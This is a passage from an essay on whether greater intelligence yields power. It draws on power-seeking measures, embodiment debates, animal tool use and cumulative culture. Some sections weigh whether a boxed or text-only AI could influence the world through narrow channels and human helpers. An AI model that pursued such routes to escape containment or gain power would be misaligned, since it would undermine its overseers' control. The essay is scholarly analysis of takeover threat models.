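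The reverse is not guaranteed, because a person can have an enormous number of bits and attain nothing. This happens if all the options are irrelevant to the person's goals, like the coins in the cell, or if the controls lead to the wrong results. In a lift where every button sends it to a floor other than the one on its label, the passenger can still reach any floor, so the capacity is as large as in a normal lift. But a passenger who trusts the labels will never reach the floor they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations in random one-step environments that excluded both problems. The measures were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

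### Knowing which button to press

A passenger in the miswired lift could try each button once, write down where it goes and from then on reach any floor. The lift, the buttons and the capacity are unchanged, but the passenger has gone from complete failure to complete success by learning. In these models, cognitive ability gives power by letting the agent use more of what the channel makes possible.

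Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, have a measure that makes this easier to see. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a given starting state, they draw a goal at random, work out the best result that any course of action could achieve, and then average over many goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[ V^{*}_{R}(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

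R is a goal, written as a reward for being in each state. V* is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state because the agent's choices don't affect it, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for ever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has 2/3, and one with five choices has 5/6. The stuck agent's score is above zero because the world will sometimes be the way it wants by chance. We would call that luck, so 1/2 is the right baseline for having no power.

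Turner and colleagues prefer their measure, POWER, to empowerment, partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their small example worlds, the empowerment score depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. But POWER depends on which goals it averages over. If the only goal is to be in a certain dead end, that dead end gets the highest possible score. And if each state is given a random reward, a state in which an army has moved counts the same as one in which a coin has turned over.

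POWER also assumes that the agent will find the best course of action. As Turner and colleagues point out, some course of action would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They illustrate the problem with a world that has five final states. Three are easy to find. Reaching each of the other two takes one particular action, and the number of actions to choose from is a one followed by ten billion zeros. If rewards are again between 0 and 1, a newcomer who acts at random scores 1/2, an agent that has learned the way to the three easy states scores 3/4, and an agent that knows everything scores 5/6.

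All of the increase comes from knowledge, and the environment sets the maximum of 5/6. That maximum already includes everything the agent could obtain step by step, so bootstrapping can't exceed it. People who disagree about disembodied minds could therefore accept the formula and still disagree about the numbers to put into it, namely how many valuable states can be reached from a text connection and how hard the routes are to find. Someone who thinks able people already know most of the good routes will expect little from a better mind. A superintelligence would have much more to gain if many good routes were hidden but it could find them by reasoning, though reasoning would hardly help if nothing distinguished those routes from the rest, as with the two actions in the example.

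### A sealed mind and a man who could blink

A mind completely sealed off from the outside world has zero empowerment over it, and its POWER there is no higher than luck would give it. The same is true if only its outputs are blocked. A mind that receives every newspaper and camera feed on Earth but can't send anything out could become extremely well informed without affecting the world at all.

This answer depends on what counts as an observation. Klyubin and colleagues allow the agent's own memory to count, in which case a sealed mind that can decide what to think about and remember it later would have a great deal of empowerment, but only over itself. A real machine would also be very hard to seal this thoroughly. Anyone who built it to learn something from it would presumably look at its answers. Even a yes or no answer carries one bit, and twenty of them allow more than a million different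 sequences.

Jean-Dominique Bauby's case shows how little a mind can need in order to act. He was the editor of the French magazine *Elle* when a stroke in 1995 left him almost completely paralysed, though his mind was clear and he could still blink his left eye. His helper, Claude Mendibil, recited the alphabet with the most common French letters first, and he blinked when she reached the letter he wanted. He dictated a memoir this way, composing each passage in his head and memorising it beforehand. The book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, came out in 1997.

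Bauby is usually estimated to have taken about two minutes per word. A choice among 26 letters carries at most 4.7 bits, so a five-letter word carries at most 23.5 bits, and he was sending no more than about a fifth of a bit per second. A language model with a text connection can write a page in the time he needed for a word. If a person can write a book that people read around the world through a channel as slow as his, slowness is unlikely to stop an AI system from having effects.

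The book needed Bauby's mind, since nobody else could have written it, but it also needed the hospital staff who kept him alive, Mendibil, a publisher, and people to print and sell it. If Mendibil had left the room, the same blinks would have done nothing. Bauby also didn't have to win over all these people as a stranger, because he had a career, a reputation and friends from before the stroke. His case is good evidence that a tiny channel of communication can be enough when helpers are already in place, but much weaker evidence that a mind could obtain such helpers. It also shows that help has limits, because neither Bauby nor anyone helping him could repair the damage to his brain.

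### A superintelligence in the Stone Age

Gloor's example of a superintelligence in the Stone Age, from his conversation with Baumann, is nearly the reverse of Bauby's case. The machine might run out of electricity before it achieved anything. With a microphone and a loudspeaker, it could communicate at an ordinary speaking pace of 120 words a minute, 240 times as fast as Bauby. It would also know how to make steel, antibiotics and generators. But at first nobody would understand what it said, and nobody within earshot could print a book, let alone build a power station. Bauby got his book printed despite communicating far more slowly.

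The machine needs a new source of power before its battery runs out. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the whole system, including its surroundings and the energy it uses, and proposes measuring control per joule. On this view, the battery limits how many steps the machine can take. To give it a new source of power, someone would have to find ore, build a furnace, draw wire and wind a coil. Intelligence could save a lot of wasted effort, but people would still have to mine the ore. If the battery lasted for centuries, the machine would have time to learn the language and teach several generations, so the outcome would be far less certain. Gloor's example therefore depends on a shortage of time as well as tools.

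Gloor lists the features that make an environment reward intelligence, and the Stone Age already had several of them. The laws of physics were the same, nature was just as varied, and there was far more left to discover. The big differences are in ready-made tools, common languages and data. Ready-made tools and common languages let a small signal have a large effect, as the lamp does for the army, and data helps a mind find out which signal to send. The right laws of physics and plenty left to discover evidently aren't enough by themselves, at least for a mind that doesn't have long to live.

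The list also included complexity that is still predictable, though Gloor wondered whether "just difficult enough" might be better than as easy as possible. That seems right, because intelligence helps most when good moves exist but most players miss them. In noughts and crosses, a genius can only draw with a competent child, because both can find the best moves. At a fair roulette wheel, a genius does no better than anyone else, because there is no pattern to find.

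Vinding argued against Gloor that rivals in an advanced society are more capable. He also wrote that global GDP is a far better measure than IQ of how well a randomly selected person can achieve a wide variety of goals. He is probably right, since a person of ordinary ability can now cross an ocean in a day and the cleverest person in the Stone Age could not. But everyone alive at the same time lives with the same global GDP, so it can't explain why one person gets ahead of another. Gloor was talking about a cleverer agent's advantage over its competitors, which could grow even as they become more capable.

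The simple grid has no rivals, because nothing on it responds to the agent. Salge and colleagues describe research on agents that share an environment and each try to increase their own empowerment. In some set-ups, one agent can gain only if another loses, while in others all of them end up with high empowerment. A richer society would help a newcomer most in the second kind of situation, where people have no reason to get in its way. Where they do have a reason, Vinding's point is much stronger. Gloor partly concedes this, because he expected a future superintelligence to have an easier time only if people failed to protect their tools from it. His example was an action film in which a computer controls a city's street lights. That would work only in a society already full of computers, which would also have engineers who could disconnect the lights.

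## Whether a body is needed for thinking or only for acting

Gloor's machine in the Stone Age can think but lacks the means to act. Some philosophers and roboticists have doubted that such a machine is possible, because they believe intelligence depends on having a body. Vinding's point about the limbless head was different, since the head can still plan an escape. If a mind needs a body to become intelligent, a mind on a computer will never have much intelligence to turn into power. But a mind that needs a body only to use its intelligence might be able to act through other people and their machines.

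### Dreyfus, Brooks and the brain in a bottle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that thinking needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He suggested that a "brain in a bottle" might be unable to cope with new kinds of situations, because coping with them might depend on practical activity as well as a flexible nervous system. Abstract, logical thought might develop from bodily skills and continue to depend on them. If so, nobody could build the logical part first and add the body later.

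Dreyfus took his main evidence from perception. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax, but like moisture if you think it is fresh. If you reach for water and drink milk by mistake, you taste neither at first. Once you realise that it is milk, you can tell whether it is fresh or sour. In both cases, your grasp of the whole determines how the details look or taste. He also used two ideas from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as we live it). The "outer horizon" is the vague background, such as a chess player's sense of the whole game while studying one corner of the board. The "inner horizon" is what we assume an object has beyond the part we can see, as when we see a house and not just a façade.

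Dreyfus thought that a computer couldn't have either horizon, because it has to take in each piece of information explicitly or not at all. Working up from the details to the whole would take an unwieldy amount of calculation. In his view, people avoid this because their bodies anticipate what is coming, and this anticipation is part of their power to move and handle things. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* gives a related example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in which mountains are tall for us, and whether we can cross them depends on what our bodies can do.

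Dreyfus didn't think AI was impossible in principle. According to the summary of *Mind Over Machine*, he thought a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI researcher Seymour Papert mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

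The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view by building machines. At the time, a typical robot used its sensors to update an internal model of the room, worked out a plan and then carried it out. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that had no central model and were built in layers, each connecting sensors to movement. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The lower layers could work without the higher ones. His robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, argued that we can explain learning and skilful action without assuming that the mind or brain represents the world.

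Brooks also appealed to evolution. Animals that could sense their surroundings and move well took billions of years to evolve, while language and expert knowledge arrived very late and quickly. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can get about in the world, and that engineers should therefore start with something like an insect and work upwards.

### Minds that learned from records

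The most capable AI systems learned mostly from recorded text and images, and none of them had to learn to walk first. This makes them a good test of the claim that thinking needs a body.

In 1972, Dreyfus wrote that no one knew how to begin building a machine that could take dictation from anyone, and he thought further progress unlikely. Machines at the time could recognise between 20 and 100 distinct sound patterns. The difficulty, he argued, was that people hear the same sound differently depending on the meaning they expect. He was right about how people hear, but computers can now take dictation without having bodies, because they learned what to expect from large collections of recorded speech.

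Original mathematics is a harder test. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967. Dreyfus ridiculed such optimism, and in 2007 he said "I figure I won and it's over", according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. Simon's forecast came true about six decades late. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. It also cites a reported Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

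Finding a major proof takes more than following the logic. A mathematician also has to sense which of countless approaches is worth pursuing, much as a chess player senses which part of the board matters, and Dreyfus thought this sort of ability required a body. He had conceded that computers dealt "brilliantly" with abstract logical relations, but he could not have explained a computer's major proof by that skill alone.

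A better defense of Dreyfus is that he was writing about programs that follow explicit rules, and nobody wrote down the rules for what a language model knows. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he challenged optimists to show how a machine could ignore the human context of its task, or how to program that context in. Language models do neither, because they learn the context from examples. His criticism of rule-following programs may well have been right, but he also wrote that the abilities in question were "possible only for embodied beings", and systems without bodies now have many of them.

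Another objection is that the records came from people with bodies. Someone had to climb mountains before anybody could write about climbing them, so a language model might be said to draw on other people's bodily experience. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), Emmanuel Pothos and Dominic Widdows attribute humanity's greatest achievements to language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They trace the current limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

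The point about records is historically true, but it shows only that somebody needed a body, not that every mind does. A geographer who has never left home can know a great deal about the Andes because other people went there. For a mind starting today, the records already exist, just as the electricity and the factories do, though they omit whatever people never wrote down, including the tacit knowledge that Baumann mentioned. Starting a machine on a planet without any records would be a much stricter test of whether thinking can begin without a body, but nobody has done this.

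### Coffee mugs and neon signs

Dreyfus noticed that computers were worst at the kind of intelligence people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. Some of this weakness remains. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that most people should find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

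Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every closely related version of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

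To build the exam, the researchers started only with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore a better guide to where models make mistakes than to how often they make them in ordinary use. The 73% figure also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. The gap may be closing, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

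Other tests have produced similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks that call for an intuitive understanding of images. Of these failures, 53% were mistakes about something visible in the image, 41% were mistakes in inferring what the image only implied, and 5% were mistakes in abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of 2,876 items in all three attempts. The researchers then added GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model at perceiving colours.

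These results support Dreyfus and Brooks on which tasks are hard for machines, but they don't show that a machine needs a body to see. Models may misread pictures because of how they convert images into numbers, or because they were trained less on pictures than on text. Researchers could test whether a body matters by training two otherwise identical models, letting one also control a robot, and comparing how well they count mugs. If abstract thought rested on the abilities we share with animals, it is hard to see how systems that miscount mugs could prove major theorems.

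In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, and to make errors that few humans would make. They argue that such errors don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence, and that excellent results on one kind of task don't show broad ability. They also think it unfair to judge a mind outside the environment it depends on. Putting a language model's server in the desert without power and calling it incompetent would be like a dolphin calling humans incompetent because they do poorly in the sea.

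The point about fairness is a good one about intelligence, but it doesn't matter to questions of power. The server in the desert is powerless however clever its model is. Errors of perception also matter more for power than for intelligence, because a mind that acts through cameras and machines has to see what the machines are doing.

### Acting in order to think

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers also deny that thinking happens only in the head, and they argue that it can extend beyond the body. Their paper *The Extended Mind* (1998) discusses the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players therefore often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant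 did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that turning the shape with a button should count too, because the only difference is where the turning happens.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs, a step that the philosopher Brie Gertler considers more contentious. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily find the information in it and automatically trusts it. He also wrote the address down because he had accepted it at the time,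 though they are less sure that this is necessary for belief.

An AI agent that always consults its own file of notes could meet these conditions about as well as Otto does. The extended mind thesis therefore doesn't show that a machine needs a body, but it does suggest that a mind with nothing outside itself would think less well. Clark and Chalmers call such a mind the "Naked Mind", a package of abilities that we can take anywhere. They agree that it is interesting in its own right, but point out that human brains develop among words and tools and learn to rely on them. They suggest that the recent rapid growth of human intellect may owe as much to language as to changes inside the head.

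If Clark and Chalmers are right, it is harder to compare minds apart from their tools. They allow that another person can hold some of our beliefs for us. The deposed ruler seemed to have the same memory after losing the throne as before. But if an adviser had supplied the ruler with names for thirty years, as Nell Wooden did for her husband, the basketball coach John Wooden, at crowded tournaments, then a ruler who lost the adviser would lose part of a mind as well as an army. Vinding, who thinks minds themselves are made of tools, would presumably welcome this conclusion. We can still ask which notebooks, programs and advisers a mind had at the beginning and which it obtained later.

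### Hands or intelligence first

The dispute over whether hands make humans intelligent is more than 2,300 years old. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle reports that the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras thought humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle thought it more reasonable that humans have hands because they are the most intelligent. He compared nature to a prudent man, who would sooner give a flute to a flute player than teach a flute's owner to play.

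Aristotle also disagreed with people who said that humans were the worst equipped of all animals because they were barefoot, naked and unarmed. He replied that other animals each have one means of defence and can never change it, whereas a hand can hold a spear, a sword or anything else. Yudkowsky's essay also begins with an animal that has no claws or armour, but Aristotle gives the hand more credit than Yudkowsky does.

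Biologists no longer think that nature gives organs to the animals that will use them best. William Ogle's introduction to his 1882 translation of Aristotle's *Parts of animals* includes a materialist's reply to Aristotle, that intelligence was not the reason man received the hand. Fossils give some support to Anaxagoras's view that having hands made humans intelligent. More than three million years ago, human ancestors were walking upright, which freed their hands, but their brains were not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Most of the growth in brain size came after the first stone tools.

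Aristotle's point still holds in a modified form. Hands that could make a spear are most useful to an animal that can work out how to make one, and designing spears does little good if the animal can't hold them. Economists call two inputs complements if each adds little without the other. If hands and brains were complements, an improvement in either would have made improvements in the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to give either all the credit.

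A language model didn't go through this history. It can plan without ever having had hands, although people with hands produced its training data. So even if Anaxagoras's explanation is correct for humans, it doesn't apply to machines. A language model is more like Aristotle's flute player without a flute, because it can plan but has no hands to carry out the plan.

### Clever animals with other bodies

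If intelligence brings power only to those with suitable bodies, clever animals without hands should have little power. Bottlenose dolphins have large brains and long lives. In Hawaii, Louis Herman's team taught dolphins artificial languages in which word order mattered, and one dolphin could tell an instruction to take a hoop to a pipe from one to take the pipe to the hoop. In Shark Bay, Australia, some wild dolphins wear sponges on their snouts while searching the sea floor, probably for protection, and young dolphins learn this from their mothers. But dolphins have no limbs that can grip, and nobody can light a fire under water, so dolphins can't make pottery or smelt metal.

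New Caledonian crows have only beaks and feet to work with. Pothos and Widdows cite reports that these crows make hooked tools for catching insects, and that corvids (the crow family) solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. In an Oxford laboratory, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift out a small bucket of food. Researchers later saw wild-caught crows bending twigs in a similar way, so Betty may have relied more on a habit of her species than on sudden insight. Hand-raised young crows start using tools even if nobody shows them how.

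Octopuses have eight flexible arms covered in suckers, and they can open jars. Researchers in Indonesia filmed some carrying coconut shell halves to use as shelters later. In a 1992 experiment by Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto, octopuses that had watched another octopus choose one of two coloured balls usually attacked the same colour. However, the common octopus lives for only a year or two, and the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young anything.

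Elephants have none of these handicaps. They live on land for 60 years or more, stay with their families for much of that time and have a trunk that can lift a log or pick up a peanut. In Thailand, Asian elephants learned to bring food within reach by pulling a rope at the same time as a partner, and to wait if the partner was late. At the National Zoo in Washington, a young elephant called Kandula rolled a large plastic cube under some fruit and stood on it. He also had sticks but did not use them to reach the fruit. The researchers suggested that holding a stick gets in the way of smelling and feeling food, because an elephant uses its trunk for all three.

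The octopus and the elephant show that good limbs are not enough to produce technology. The dolphin is much harder to interpret, because dolphins differ from humans in their minds as well as their limbs. As far as anyone knows, no other animal has a language with anything like the range of ours. Pothos and Widdows think such a language is the only requirement for humanity's greatest achievements that many animals fail to meet, and they deny that human intelligence is otherwise different in kind. If they are right, hands alone would probably not have led dolphins to build anything like a city. The elephant is the most awkward case for people who credit human dominance mainly to the body, though they can partly explain it by pointing out that the trunk has to serve two purposes.

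A clean test would put a human mind in a dolphin's body. Bauby's case comes closest, and he depended on his helpers. Dolphins near Laguna in southern Brazil also get help from people. They drive fish towards fishers standing in shallow water, who throw their nets when a dolphin makes a particular movement, and both sides catch more. The dolphins benefit from nets they could never have made or thrown. But the arrangement serves a single purpose, and the dolphins can't ask the fishers for a different tool, whereas a language model could at least ask for anything it could describe.

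## Inherited culture as a source of human power

Good limbs can't fully explain human dominance, since elephants have agile trunks and octopuses have eight arms, but neither has ever farmed or smelted metal. The first premise of the argument that intelligence brings power is that humans dominate because of their greater cognitive ability. Some anthropologists attribute human dominance mostly to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits, improves and passes on.

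### The cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) begins his case for the brain's usefulness with food. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Over many generations, prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences. Humans can get around a defence within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect and working together. Once people have learned to soak the poison out of a root, the plant can respond only by evolving. Pinker calls this way of living the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

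His example is how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They light crusts from old termite nests at the entrance, because these burn slowly and give off a lot of smoke. They seal the other entrances with earth when they see smoke rising from them. On one hunt, after the men had dug several holes without success, one of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

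Pinker also mentions the large animals that prehistoric humans are thought to have wiped out whenever they first entered an ecosystem. His theory explains this well, since the animals had no time to evolve a defence against unfamiliar hunters. Gloor used the same extinctions against Baumann. They are good evidence that humans had great power over other animals long before anyone could write or work metal. They don't show whether that power came from brains or culture, because the hunters arrived with both.

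Pinker's other evidence also fits either explanation. Men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more food than they produce until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32, well after they are fully grown. They evidently have a lot to learn, much of it from older hunters. Pinker agrees and counts language, cooperation and learning from others as parts of the cognitive niche. He differs from his critics mainly over how much people work out for themselves.

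### Franklin's crew and the Polar Inuit

In *The cultural niche*, the anthropologists Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that nobody is clever enough to work out how to live in even a single habitat. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C.

The Inuit of the region made winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They kept their boots waterproof with a double stitch and needles that made holes narrower than the thread. To catch a seal, a hunter opened one of its breathing holes in the ice and sniffed to check that the seal still used it. He felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. Then he covered most of the hole with snow, hung a bit of down over the gap and waited, sometimes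 for hours, until the down moved. The region had no springy wood for bows, so the Inuit made short ones from driftwood, horn or antler and lashed woven sinew to the back to stop them from breaking.

In 1845, Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for the Northwest Passage, a sea route along the north coast of North America. He had Arctic experience, two ships, a carefully chosen crew, food for three years and a large library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men set out on foot. According to Boyd, in *Culture*, all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The local name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He went to the Netsilik, the Inuit who lived there, and they taught him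 to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His party survived and went on to make the first successful voyage through the passage.

Boyd and colleagues treat this as close to an experiment. The British sailors had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and two years to use them, but they starved. The comparison isn't clean, because Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. There were also 129 of them, while the Inuit lived in small groups and Amundsen's party numbered seven. Even a crew of expert seal hunters might have struggled to feed so many.

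The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they were already used to living in the Arctic. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and none of the usual Inuit fish spears. They couldn't hunt caribou, they caught few of the Arctic char that filled the local streams, and their numbers fell. They remembered that these tools existed but couldn't work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew again.

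This is hard to blame on a lack of intelligence, since the same people did well once somebody showed them how. They had strong reasons to reinvent the kayak and about 40 years to do it. But there were very few of them, so we can't infer that a large population would also have failed.

### How people improve things they don't understand

Boyd and colleagues use the example of a bow to explain how people came to have these tools when no individual could have invented them. Someone who designs a bow from scratch will probably get it wrong. Someone who slightly changes a fairly good bow has about an even chance of improving it, even if the change is random. Because people can copy, each generation can start with its parents' best bow, while animals that can't copy have to start from scratch.

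People can copy a good technique without knowing why it is good. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots further than yours and is thicker, less tapered and plaited differently. You can copy all three features, even if only the plaiting matters. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy every step that an adult shows them, including visibly unnecessary ones, while chimpanzees mostly skip those steps and get the reward more efficiently. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish species that often contain toxins, which reduces poisoning, but the women give different explanations of why the taboos work.

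If copying only saves people the trouble of learning for themselves, copiers will multiply until many of them are copying habits that no longer suit the conditions. They then do no better on average than people who learn everything for themselves. Copying makes a whole population more capable only if it also leads to better techniques, for example because people experiment when that is easy and otherwise copy.

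Boyd and colleagues also describe how hunters in West Greenland learned to shoot from kayaks. At first they couldn't, because the kayak veered off course while they were aiming. In 1824, a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him, but their versions were crude, and out of embarrassment they attached them below the waterline, where nobody could see them. These plates kept the kayak steady. Over the next 50 years, other hunters refined them into a proper keel.

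Much of this happened through luck and imitation, but Reimer also had to see that a device for steering a large ship might help a small boat, and the younger men had to notice that their mistake was an improvement. The story is evidence against the idea that such inventions come from a lone genius, but it doesn't show that the hunters could have done without reasoning.

### Island toolkits

If useful techniques come from many people who learn from one another, larger groups should have better tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this on ten island societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted each society's tools for fishing and gathering seafood around the time of early contact with Europeans and scored each tool by its number of parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored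 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. The number of kinds of tool ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, and smaller populations had simpler tools. Differences in cognitive ability can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

Population may not be the right explanation either. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found that, across 40 small societies, differences in population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. But *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the eight studies that had also considered other causes and found that only two supported a link with population. Four of the others linked complex tools only to environmental risk, with people having more elaborate tools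 where their food supply was less secure.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the number of people who share techniques should matter, rather than the census population. A small group in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a very large pool. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because contact is difficult to measure centuries later. The paper also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups developed better skills. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reported a conflicting result from an experiment with paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. Seeing more designs may have overloaded the participants' memory.

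### Tasmania and Henrich's formula

The best-known case in this dispute is Tasmania. People with sophisticated toolmaking skills walked there from Australia 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea later cut the island off. According to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), about 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century and hunted with rocks and crude clubs. In 2004, Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to keep its more difficult skills alive. Henrich and colleagues give his model as:

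$$\Delta \bar{z} = p\left[-\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)\right]$$

The left side is the change in average skill from one generation to the next. N is the number of people whom learners can learn from, α is how much skill a typical learner loses through imperfect copying, and β is how widely learners' results vary. ε is a constant, about 0.577. Learners copy the most skilled person a share p of the time and their own parents the rest of the time. Most learners who copy the most skilled person end up less skilled, but in a large enough group somebody will get lucky and do better, and the next generation can copy that person.

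Skill grows if ln N is greater than α/β − 0.577. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 616 people to avoid losing the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β, the group needs about 1,674 people.

Vaesen and colleagues object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues reply that as long as people sometimes learn from others, how often they do so changes only the speed of growth or decline, not the dividing line between the two. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that the model leaves out a group's ability to make up for lost talent by practising more.

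Their factual objection is more damaging. Bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) also finds that the Tasmanian data don't support the model. Henrich and colleagues left the details of Tasmania for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on this one case.

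Tasmania is therefore a poor example of a society losing complex technology, and the Polar Inuit are a much better one. The dispute has little bearing on the first premise, because both sides assume that people inherit most of their skills. They disagree about what makes that inheritance grow or shrink.

### Toddlers and apes

Comparing a modern adult with a chimpanzee can't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, because the adult has had decades of teaching. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), the psychologists Herrmann, Call and colleagues instead tested young children, who had not yet been taught much. They gave the same 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children should have been ahead in everything if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly in social tasks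 if humans are specialised for learning from others.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

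The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall and did far worse at using a stick. They scored about twice as high on the social tasks, and the gap was largest for learning a solution by watching someone else.

Similar scores on the physical tasks don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees have similar physical reasoning, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and a toddler's brain still has a lot of growing to do. Participants could also get most of the physical tasks right some of the time by guessing, which makes real differences in skill harder to see. Humans designed and ran all the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage, but Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that apes did worse at such tasks with a human partner than with another ape. They do take seriously that the children were better at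 most of the tasks about causes. Humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

If we accept the results, they both support and weaken the first premise. They count against the idea that humans have more of every mental ability. But learning from others is itself a cognitive ability, and a tenfold difference between species in how reliably they can do it is very large. Boyd and colleagues credit human success to a "uniquely developed ability to learn from others", and reject only the claim that superior cognitive ability explains that success on its own.

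### Steps from zero to one

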